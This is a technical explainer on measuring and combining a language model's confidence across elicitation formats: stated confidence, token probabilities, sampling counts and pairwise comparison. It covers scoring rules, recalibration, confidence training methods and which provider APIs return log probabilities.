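# Combining a language model's probability estimates across elicitation formats

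## What the four formats measure and how to score them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks a token. People who rely on the text usually want to know a different probability, that an answer is right or that a claim about the world is true. Most models have no separate output for this, so researchers use elicitation formats, which are ways of getting the probability from the model. Different formats often give different numbers for the same claim, so researchers have to decide whether to trust one or combine them, for instance by averaging.

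Suppose a model is asked "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" and answers "1869". (This is correct, but the numbers below are invented.) When a user asks how likely the answer is to be right, the model writes 0.95, which is its verbalized confidence. The token probability is 0.65, the probability that the model's output distribution gives the tokens of "1869". The sampling frequency is 0.70, because 14 of 20 fresh samples give the year 1869. For pairwise comparison, the user pairs the Suez answer with the model's answers to other questions, one at a time, and asks which of the two is more likely to be right. The model picks the Suez answer most of the time. A ranking method turns many such choices into a score.

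*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes asking the model, reading token probabilities and counting samples in its classification of methods. Pairwise comparison is newer. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) treats questions as players in a tournament and scores them with rating systems like those used in chess.

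### Three quantities behind the numbers

The estimates 0.95 and 0.65 contradict each other only if they are probabilities of the same thing. *Not One Belief* (2026) lists verbalized confidence and the likelihood of the answer's tokens among the measures that papers on multi-turn conversations treat as interchangeable, but the two may not describe the same thing.

Most users want to know the chance that the answer is right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that the final answer is correct given the question and the response. It distinguishes this from the probability that the model gives the answer, which token probabilities describe. The paper studies math problems with written-out working, where the two probabilities can differ greatly. If the model makes a mistake early in its working, it may then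 give the resulting wrong answer with a probability near 1.

Sampling frequency also estimates the chance that the model gives the answer. Treating it as a measure of belief requires an assumption that Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call sampling faithfulness: the share of samples that give an answer equals the model's credence, or degree of belief, in it. Papers that count samples usually make this assumption without stating it. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking tokens, can easily break it. At a temperature of zero, the model will give the same year nearly every time, so the sampling frequency goes to about 1.0 even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Token probability can mislead too, because the model may split its probability between wordings such as "1869" and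 "It opened in 1869". That could explain the gap between the token probability of 0.65 and the sampling frequency of 0.70, but so could random variation, since a frequency of 0.70 from 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.10.

In forecasting, the probability that an event will happen can differ from the probability that the model gives a particular answer. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model predicting a toss will be right most often if it always answers "heads", so the probability of that answer is 1.0 while the probability of heads is 0.6. A model that answered "heads" in only 60% of its samples would match the coin but be right less often, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants event probabilities should have the model write them out.

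Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, take the opposite view of what models should do. They argue that a text about a fair coin has a natural distribution over its next word, and that the token probabilities should match it. In the models they tested, the probabilities matched poorly even in simple cases, and the order and frequency of the words affected them. Whichever view is right, token probabilities cannot be taken as the probabilities of events without checking.

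Forecasting benchmarks tend to elicit probabilities directly. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) have each model state a probability for every outcome in a prediction market because, they argue, future events are random and a single best guess discards information. For a yes-or-no event, the probability that "yes" is correct is the probability of the event. One prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) also has the model give its confidence in the probability it just stated, again from 0 to 1. A model might answer 0.6 and then 0.9, where 0.9 is its confidence in the 0.6 rather than a second estimate of the event's probability.

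A plain stated confidence can be the model's chance of answering a question correctly, which it can state before it answers, or the chance that a solution it has already produced is correct. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions both. In the Suez example, the answer "1869" is correct, and if the six other samples are all wrong, a fresh answer has about a 70% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 0.95 would therefore be too high if the model gave it before answering, but slightly low if it gave it after answering "1869".

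| Format | Suez example | What the raw result describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.95 | The chance that the answer is right, if the prompt asks for that |
| Token probability | 0.65 | The chance that the model writes the answer in this wording |
| Sampling frequency | 0.70 | The chance that the model gives this answer in any wording |
| Pairwise comparison | Beats most other answers | The answer's rank among others, with no probability attached |

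### Why an average needs a common target

The average of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.70 is 0.77, but we can't judge whether that is a good estimate without knowing what quantity it estimates. Suppose that 0.95 were exactly the chance that the answer is right and 0.65 exactly the chance that the model writes it. Their average, 0.80, would match neither. Averaging can help when several noisy estimates target the same quantity, because their errors may partly offset each other, but in this example the two numbers measure different quantities and have no errors to offset.

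Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, state as a minimum condition that the verbalized score, the token score and the right-or-wrong label must all refer to the same answer to the same question. They call this the alignment rule. When they deliberately broke it by reading the token probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the token score fell by 0.458 on average in the prompt the model had answered. The same mistake can occur with sampling. If 14 of the 20 samples had given 1859, the year digging began, the 0.70 would be the score for 1859, and averaging it with a 0.95 for 1869 would make no sense.

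Scoring the same answer is not enough, though, since 0.95 and 0.65 are both scores for "1869". One can turn a token probability or a sampling frequency into a probability of being right by assuming sampling faithfulness or by recalibrating. Recalibration uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a function that maps each raw score to a probability of being right. Changing the question can also help. In P(True), a method that Ma and colleagues test, the model judges its own answer, and the score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This score is a token probability that targets correctness, although it may still be very inaccurate.

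Pairwise comparison scores need graded answers or some other anchor before they can be averaged with probabilities. They rate each answer only relative to the others, so even if a hundred answers are all wrong, one will still get the highest score. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't fix this.

### Calibration, discrimination and four ways to score them

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed rates, so that about 70% of the answers given 0.7 are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single 0.95 for "1869" is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Matta and colleagues point out that scores well calibrated on a whole benchmark can be badly calibrated on one topic within it. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale, so a pairwise score can discriminate well without being a probability. Good calibration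 in one format does not guarantee it in another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse.

An invented example with ten answers is enough to compute the usual measures. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.6 to the other five, two of which are right. Its accuracy is 60%.

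The **Brier score** is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 0.9, the four right answers add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total over the ten answers is 2.25, so the mean is 0.225. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the lowest expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.70 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 0.95 gives 0.27.

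A Brier score means little without a reference. Giving 0.6 to all ten answers scores 0.24, so 0.225 is only slightly better. Li, Li and Cong made this comparison in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), using questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after the training cutoff, four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6) scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast at the overall rate of "yes" scored about 0.216. They also split the score into parts with the Murphy decomposition, Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the mean squared gap between stated and observed rates, resolution measures how far the groups' observed rates lie from the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on the overall rate. For the ten answers, this gives 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225. When a combined estimate scores better than the estimates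 it combines, the decomposition shows whether the gain came from better calibration or better sorting.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. The gaps here are 0.1 (0.9 confidence against 80% accuracy) and 0.2 (0.6 against 40%), so ECE is 0.15. The result depends on where the bins begin and end. A wide bin that holds an overconfident group and an underconfident one can show no gap.

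**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

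**Selective accuracy** is the accuracy on the answers that remain after the least confident are discarded. For the ten answers, it is 80% on the most confident half and 60% on the full set. Shrivastava and colleagues average it over every possible share of answers kept and report the result as an area under the curve. That average is about 0.73 for the ten answers, with ties broken at random.

Shrivastava and colleagues chose this measure because ECE can be perfect for a useless score. A model with 50% accuracy that always states 50% puts all its answers in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are equal, so its ECE is zero. Yet every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, which makes the AUROC 0.5, and discarding answers gains nothing, because the score gives no hint about which ones to discard. The Brier score is 0.25. The same thing happens with a constant 0.6 on the ten answers:

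| Scores for the ten answers | Brier | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on top half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the model gave them | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 0.8 and 0.4, after recalibration | 0.200 | 0 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 | 60% (expected) |

Recalibration removes the calibration error without changing the ranking. In real data, the ranking can also improve while the calibration error stays almost the same. When Kim and Kang changed the text before a fixed answer, the mean ECE of the token score went from 0.309 to 0.308, while its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

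Accuracy can also distort a comparison. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models give 1.0 to every answer, the more accurate one gets the better ECE and Brier score. Formats that score the same answers from one model avoid this problem because they share one accuracy, but it returns if sampling changes the answer. For example, one test in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) grades the majority answer among several samples, which may differ from the answer a single run would give.

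### One model, several models or several prompts

Combining formats means using several estimates from one model for the same answer. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) tests similar combinations of uncertainty quantification (UQ) scores. These ensembles learn from graded answers how to merge scores based on a model's outputs with scores based on its token probabilities. They beat the best single score on AUROC in 30 of 32 settings and on ECE in 29.

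A method that combines several models must also choose an answer, because the models may disagree. The method in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) learns how much weight to give each model's vote without using graded answers. Its accuracy is 76.9%, 2.0 points above the best single model, but it is badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.991 in its chosen answers and an ECE of 0.223.

One can also vary only the prompt, keeping the model and format fixed. Xia and colleagues describe methods that paraphrase a question several times and check whether the answers agree. Averaging over paraphrases can reduce the effect of an odd phrasing, but if every prompt asks for a stated number, the result is still verbalized confidence and retains any overstatement common to all the prompts. Mixing formats can reduce errors specific to one format, but it helps much less when the model has learned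 something false. If the training text had taught the model that the canal opened in 1859, all four formats would probably favor 1859.

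## Asking the model to state a probability

Verbalized confidence works with any model that answers in text, because it requires no access to the model's internals. It is also cheap. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that, compared with asking for a label alone, asking for a label and a confidence cost 1.7 times as much, and averaging the confidence over four samples cost 6.8 times as much. The drawback is that the stated confidence depends on how one asks for it.

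### Choosing the prompt

The shortest procedure gets the answer and the model's confidence in one reply. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, told models to answer a question and then give their confidence as an integer between two limits, where the lower limit meant no confidence and the upper limit meant absolute certainty. Alternatively, a second call can show the model the question and its answer and ask how likely the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses this method. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the second call can also include the working.

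Asking for the answer and its probability in two separate calls uses more compute but gives the researcher more control. When one prompt asks for both, the request for a probability may change the answer. With two calls, the researcher can fix the answer first, then get a probability for that same answer, such as "1869", in every format.

The second call can present the answer as the model's own or as someone else's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the two by putting the same multiple-choice answer either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's question, and reports that models are overconfident when the answer is their own. Presenting the answer as the user's is easy to try, but the framing has to stay the same across all the answers being compared.

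The model can reply with a number or a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases with probability ranges, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A phrase can be converted to a number by taking the midpoint of its range, so "Highly likely" (0.8–0.9) becomes 0.85. Using too few classes loses information. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a model trained to state "low", "medium" or "high" had an AUROC of 0.736 on math benchmarks, compared with 0.818 when it stated a probability.

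Among numeric scales, Dai and Wang got better results with 0–20 than with the usual 0–100. The 0–20 scale lowered ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it helped the four other models whose ECE they report. A likely reason is that models have less of a habit of writing "19" than of writing "95". Finer steps can't explain the gain, because a model can express every value on the 0–20 scale on a 0–100 scale too. However, the choice of scale doesn't always matter. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini's results on a set of factual questions were about the same in every confidence format.

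A prompt can also ask for more than one answer. In top-k prompting, the model gives its k best guesses with a probability for each. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, go further and ask for every plausible answer, with probabilities that sum to 1. For open-ended questions, they add a "None of the above" option to hold the probability of everything the model didn't list. For the Suez question, a model might write 0.80 for 1869, 0.12 for 1859 and 0.08 for none of the above. (*Hearsay or Fact?*, a 2026 paper, instead has the model give five weighted estimates of one claim's probability.)

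On open-ended questions, the distribution had the lowest ECE for all four models that Wang and colleagues prompted this way:

| Model | One answer, one confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

The order was the same on multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to better reasoning about alternatives, but some of it may come from making the probabilities sum to 1. When they dropped the instruction to do so, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When they then divided the stated numbers by their sum, ECE fell to 0.109, lower than with the instruction. Dividing by a sum above 1 lowers every number, which helps an overconfident model whether or not it has reasoned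 well. On open-ended questions, though, the rescaled numbers had a lower AUROC (0.674 against 0.718), so rescaling doesn't fully replace the instruction.

Asking for a distribution can also make results worse. On olympiad math problems, it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. A model that works step by step toward one result has few alternative answers to list.

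Anyone who recalibrates a stated distribution should take logarithms first. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, using the common method of temperature scaling. This method divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted on graded answers, then applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. If the inputs are stated probabilities instead of raw scores, the softmax flattens them, so that 0.99 and 0.01 become about 0.73 and 0.27 before any fitting. Taking logarithms first avoids this, and the softmax then also corrects distributions that don't sum to 1. On a task with six emotion labels, this cut the ECE of the model Mixtral from 0.169 to 0.049.

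The last choice is whether the model should reason before it states a number. Wang, Ma and Liu cite several papers in which reasoning improved confidence estimates on hard tasks, and they ask for reasoning in all their prompts. But reasoning doesn't fix the usual faults. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that models repeated the same few values with or without it. *On the Pitfalls* sampled three reasoning models on math problems and found that fewer than 5% of their stated confidences were below 0.5.

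### Overconfidence, round numbers and wording

The strongest models that Dai and Wang tested in early 2026 were still overconfident. On the 0–100 scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, and 85% of the answers with that value were right.

Stated values also cluster. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 integers. This seems to come partly from a tendency to produce certain number tokens. In two open-weight models, multiples of five had over 90% of the probability among the top tokens where the number begins. Even when the scale ran from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five, though only about a fifth of the allowed values are.

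When a model's stated confidences cluster on a few values, it is hard to choose a threshold. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the sentiment of movie reviews. It used only eight confidence values and gave 0.95 for more than half of the reviews. After the least confident 23.6% of labels were discarded, the rest were 97.9% accurate. A user who needed 98% would have to use the next threshold, which discarded 39.7%.

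Changing the scale can do more harm than changing the wording. When Dai and Wang raised the lower limit from 0 to 60, GPT-5.2's replies stayed bunched near the top, and its ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Telling the model to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference. Reversing the scale, so that low numbers meant certainty, made its confidence only slightly less informative. Kim and Kang add that stated confidence depends on which answer the model is rating.

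The probability a model states may not depend enough on the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence methods, including verbalized confidence, on 11 models in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Most methods gave steady scores when the wording of the prompt or answer changed, but struggled to give different scores to answers with different meanings. The usual measures can miss this fault. In a simulation, a score based only on each question's difficulty had an ECE of about 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. One check is to also ask for the model's confidence in a plausible wrong answer. If it states 0.95 for both 1869 and 1859, that number is little evidence for either.

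### Weighting the possible digits

When a model writes "9" on a 0–9 scale, the reply doesn't show how close it came to writing "8". If the token probabilities are available, one can recover this by averaging over the digits the model might have written. Each digit covers a tenth of the range from 0 to 1, so 9 stands for 0.95, the midpoint of its bin, 8 for 0.85 and 5 for 0.55. If the model gives these digits probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted estimate is

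0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88.

The plain reply would have been 9, or 0.95. If the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't digits, the digit weights should first be divided by their sum.

Two-digit numbers need an approximation. Merdjanovska and colleagues compute the average tens digit and the average units digit separately, then add ten times the first to the second. The result is approximate because the units probabilities are available only for the tens digit the model wrote. Suppose a model would write 95 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4. The correct average is 89. If the model happens to write 95, the method gives 10 × (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8) + 5 = 91, which is close enough for most purposes. A reply of 100 needs separate handling because its first digit is 1.

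The method also assumes that each digit is its own token. Some models have a single token for each number up to 100, so one can average over those tokens directly. The same approach works for phrases if each class begins with a different token, as in the prompt used in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026).

Across four classification datasets, Qwen3-32B stated 8 to 12 distinct values. Digit weighting increased this to between 630 and 2,227, which gives a finer ranking. On the movie reviews, reaching 98% accuracy meant discarding 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Average selective accuracy rose from 0.713 to 0.736, slightly above the 0.734 from averaging four sampled confidences. ECE hardly changed (0.235 to 0.234), which makes sense because if a model puts most of its weight on high numbers, their average is high too. An overconfident model therefore still needs recalibration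 after digit weighting.

Like P(True), digit weighting uses token probabilities to estimate the chance that the answer is right. It can do this because it uses the probabilities of the tokens in the stated number rather than those in the answer.

### Training the model to state a better number

Training can change what the stated number means, by tying it to a quantity that the trainer chooses. One approach is to use a scoring rule as the training loss. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then read the probability qᵢ that it gives to each confidence value i from 0 to N, for instance from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier score over those values,

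L = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²,

where y is again the answer's grade, 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance η of being right, writing i has an expected loss of (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η). The second term doesn't depend on i, so the best value to write is the one closest to η. For a chance of 0.667, that is 67. The training needs graded answers, but nobody has to supply a target confidence.

The expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the best value, so a perfectly trained model would give digit weighting only one value to average. In practice, training falls short of this. Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions and tested them on five datasets, four of them not used in training. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen.

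The skill carried over to other formats and to another model's answers. When the trained Llama model stated its confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", a format it wasn't trained on, its AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the original model. A version trained to rate GPT-4o's answers had an ECE of 0.097 on them, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

Reinforcement learning can use a scoring rule too. The model writes a solution and a confidence c, and receives a reward of y − (c − y)². *On the Pitfalls* explains that this is difficult because the model learns only from the confidence values it writes. If it almost never writes 0.3, it gets almost no feedback on whether 0.3 would have been better. After this kind of training, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard math benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

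The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 solutions to each question. Each solution gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and its own grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so the right solutions get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the same as the success rate. Because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1, the training set includes the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns to state a confidence after both right and wrong solutions, but to imitate only the right ones.

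| Qwen3-8B | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Each figure averages eight benchmarks, and the training questions were all math. On tasks other than math, CalibSFT alone improved calibration but made the ranking worse. A model that could recognize right solutions with certainty should state 1 for those and 0 for wrong ones, but the supervised targets teach it to state 0.8 and 0.3. The later reinforcement learning can also push these probabilities further apart, because its reward depends on the actual grade.

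After both stages, the best scale was no longer clear. Probabilities in steps of 0.01 had the lowest ECE on math (0.086, against 0.141 for a 0–9 scale), but on the other tasks the 0–9 scale did better (0.167 against 0.182). Dai and Wang preferred a 0–20 scale based on prompting alone, so their finding may not carry over to models trained to state confidence.

Another idea is to sample a model many times and train it to state the result in a single reply. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got 57.2% right. Cacioli preregistered the protocol and stopping rule before the evaluation began. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for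 all ten. The protocol kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers.

AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to chance, and accuracy fell to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low targets, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95%.

Cacioli then trained again without the filter, a step outside the preregistered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets, shuffled between questions, stayed at 0.501, so practicing the format alone didn't produce the gain. But the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Of the answers it rated 95%, 77.1% were right, compared with 22.3% of those it rated 5%. Recalibration could replace these two values with 77% and 22%, but it couldn't add any in between.

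The title is also slightly misleading, since the targets are based on how many sampled answers are correct, which requires an answer key, rather than on how often the model gives a particular answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, that answer has a sampling frequency of 1.0, but the target here would be 5%. For the same reason, counting matching answers could not be expected to reach the AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for the ten-sample signal.

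Accuracy fell to 49.7% without the filter and by almost the same amount with it, so the wrong answers in the training set were probably not the main cause. CalibSFT alone lowered Qwen3-8B's math accuracy by less than one percentage point. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap, but anyone who trains a model to state its confidence should check whether its answers have become worse.

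## Reading token probabilities and counting sampled answers

Token probability and sampling frequency both come from the model's output distribution, so neither depends on how well the model can state its confidence as a number. The two should roughly agree when the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning. They can differ widely if the model reasons first, because the reasoning may settle the answer before the model writes the answer's first token.

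### Scores from the answer's tokens

In a multiple-choice question, a single token gives the answer. Suppose the Suez question offers A (1849), B (1859), C (1869) and D (1879), and the model gives "C" a probability of 0.52, "B" 0.20, "A" 0.05 and "D" 0.03. The other 0.20 is on tokens such as "The". The normalized option-letter probability of C is its share of the letters' total, 0.52 / 0.80 = 0.65. This is the chance that the model would choose C if it had to write a letter. Recording the total is also useful, because a low total means that the model was probably about to write something else. Normalizing also hides doubt about whether the list includes the right answer, because the four normalized probabilities would sum to 1 even if every option were wrong.

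Longer answers have several tokens. The whole-answer likelihood is the product of their probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its likelihood is their product, 0.36. (Software usually returns natural logarithms, here −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693, and the likelihood is the exponential of their sum.) This is the chance that the model writes exactly this string. Each extra token can only lower it, so a long answer can have a tiny likelihood even if all the uncertainty is about wording rather than facts.

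The length-normalized likelihood corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.71. Some papers use the arithmetic mean instead, which is 0.73. Neither mean is a probability, because the values for different answers can add up to more than 1. Suppose the third token could be either of two words, each with a probability of 0.5. The model would write each of the two answers 36% of the time, but each would have a normalized likelihood of 0.71, for a total of 1.42.

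Normalizing also dilutes the effect of a single low-probability token, which might be the step where the model guessed. If a 200-token solution has one token at 0.02 and the rest at 0.999, the product is 0.016, but the geometric mean is 0.98 and the arithmetic mean is 0.99. All these scores also change with the text before the answer, as Kim and Kang found, so the prompt has to be the same for every answer being compared.

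Paraphrases cause a different problem by splitting the probability of an answer among several strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of a meaning as the sum over every string that expresses it. In the Suez example, "1869" might have a probability of 0.65, "It opened in 1869" 0.03 and "In 1869" 0.02, for a total of 0.70. A more verbose model could put 0.60 on full sentences and only 0.10 on the bare year, with the same total. Since nobody can list every wording, the likelihood of one string is only a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. Asking for the year alone or offering options narrows the gap between the two, but length normalization does not.

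### P(True)

P(True) mostly avoids the wording problem, because the answer is already in the prompt and the model writes only one more token, "True" or "False". If these have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.08, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Wording can still matter a little, since "True" and "true" are different tokens. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "True", and does the same for "False".

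The usual version of P(True) copies the question and answer into a new prompt, which the model has to process from the start. Ma and colleagues also tried appending the follow-up to the original reply, so the model could reuse its earlier computation. This version processed 88% fewer tokens and had an equal or better ECE in 10 of 15 tests. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, also append the follow-up but ask for a 0 or a 1. They estimate that the follow-up adds only about 20 tokens to a reply that typically has hundreds.

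The result depends on what the follow-up question asks. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several confidence scores on guessing games and quizzes in which the model got a new clue each turn. With Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) differed from accuracy by an average of 50 to 69 percentage points, depending on the dataset, compared with 11 to 38 points for sampling frequency. When they instead asked whether the clues so far were enough to show that the answer was the only correct one, the gap fell to between 24 and 41 points. Early in a guessing game, many answers fit the clues, and asking whether the clues are sufficient directs the model to those alternatives.

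### Which providers return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Users of a commercial model get only what the provider's API (the interface through which programs call the model) returns.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes a setting that returns the log probability of each token in the reply. Another setting also returns the most likely tokens at each position, up to 20. Twenty tokens are nearly always enough for option letters and P(True), since a token outside the top 20 has a probability of at most 1/21, or about 5%. The page lists GPT-6 Astra among the models, but it states that support for settings varies, particularly for newer reasoning models.

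Posts on OpenAI's developer forum describe whether earlier models returned log probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got log probabilities from both models with reasoning effort set to "none", but got an empty list after requiring a fixed output structure.

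Google has moved away from offering log probabilities. It added them to the Gemini API on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (2025). A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them had begun to fail on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. When J_Kvt asked about this in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. The reply doesn't mention Gemini 4, so a user of that model should send a test request first.

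If a provider returns token probabilities only when reasoning is off, those probabilities may come from a much less accurate version of the model than the one with reasoning on. Averaging them with answers sampled with reasoning on would mix estimates from two different versions. OpenAI's setting covers only the tokens in the visible message, so a user can't compute a score over the hidden reasoning.

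### Counting sampled answers

Sampling works with every provider because it needs only the text of the replies. To estimate each answer's probability, one sends the same question n times, each in a fresh conversation, groups the answers by meaning, and divides each group's size by n. OpenAI's API can return up to 128 replies to a single request, but it charges for the tokens in all of them.

If the model gives an answer with probability p, the standard error of the measured share is

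√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model gives an answer with probability 0.7, the standard error of that answer's sampled frequency is 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.07 with 40, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If 7 of the 10 match the answer, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89.

The formula fails when all the samples agree, because it gives an error of zero. But a model that gives an answer with probability 0.74 will still give it in all ten samples about 5% of the time. Even 40 matching samples rule out only probabilities below about 0.93. A simple fix is to add one imaginary match and one imaginary miss, which turns 10 out of 10 into 11/12, or 0.92.

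Choosing the most common answer and then reporting its share of the same samples also biases the result upward. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one in a set of ten samples has an average share of 0.62. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having the model answer once, then drawing separate samples and counting how many match that answer. This also lets a researcher score an answer that isn't the most common one, which is necessary when every format has to refer to the same answer.

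Temperature changes the quantity that the samples estimate. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, this gives the likelier token:

| Temperature | Probability of the likelier token |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 2.0 | 0.60 |

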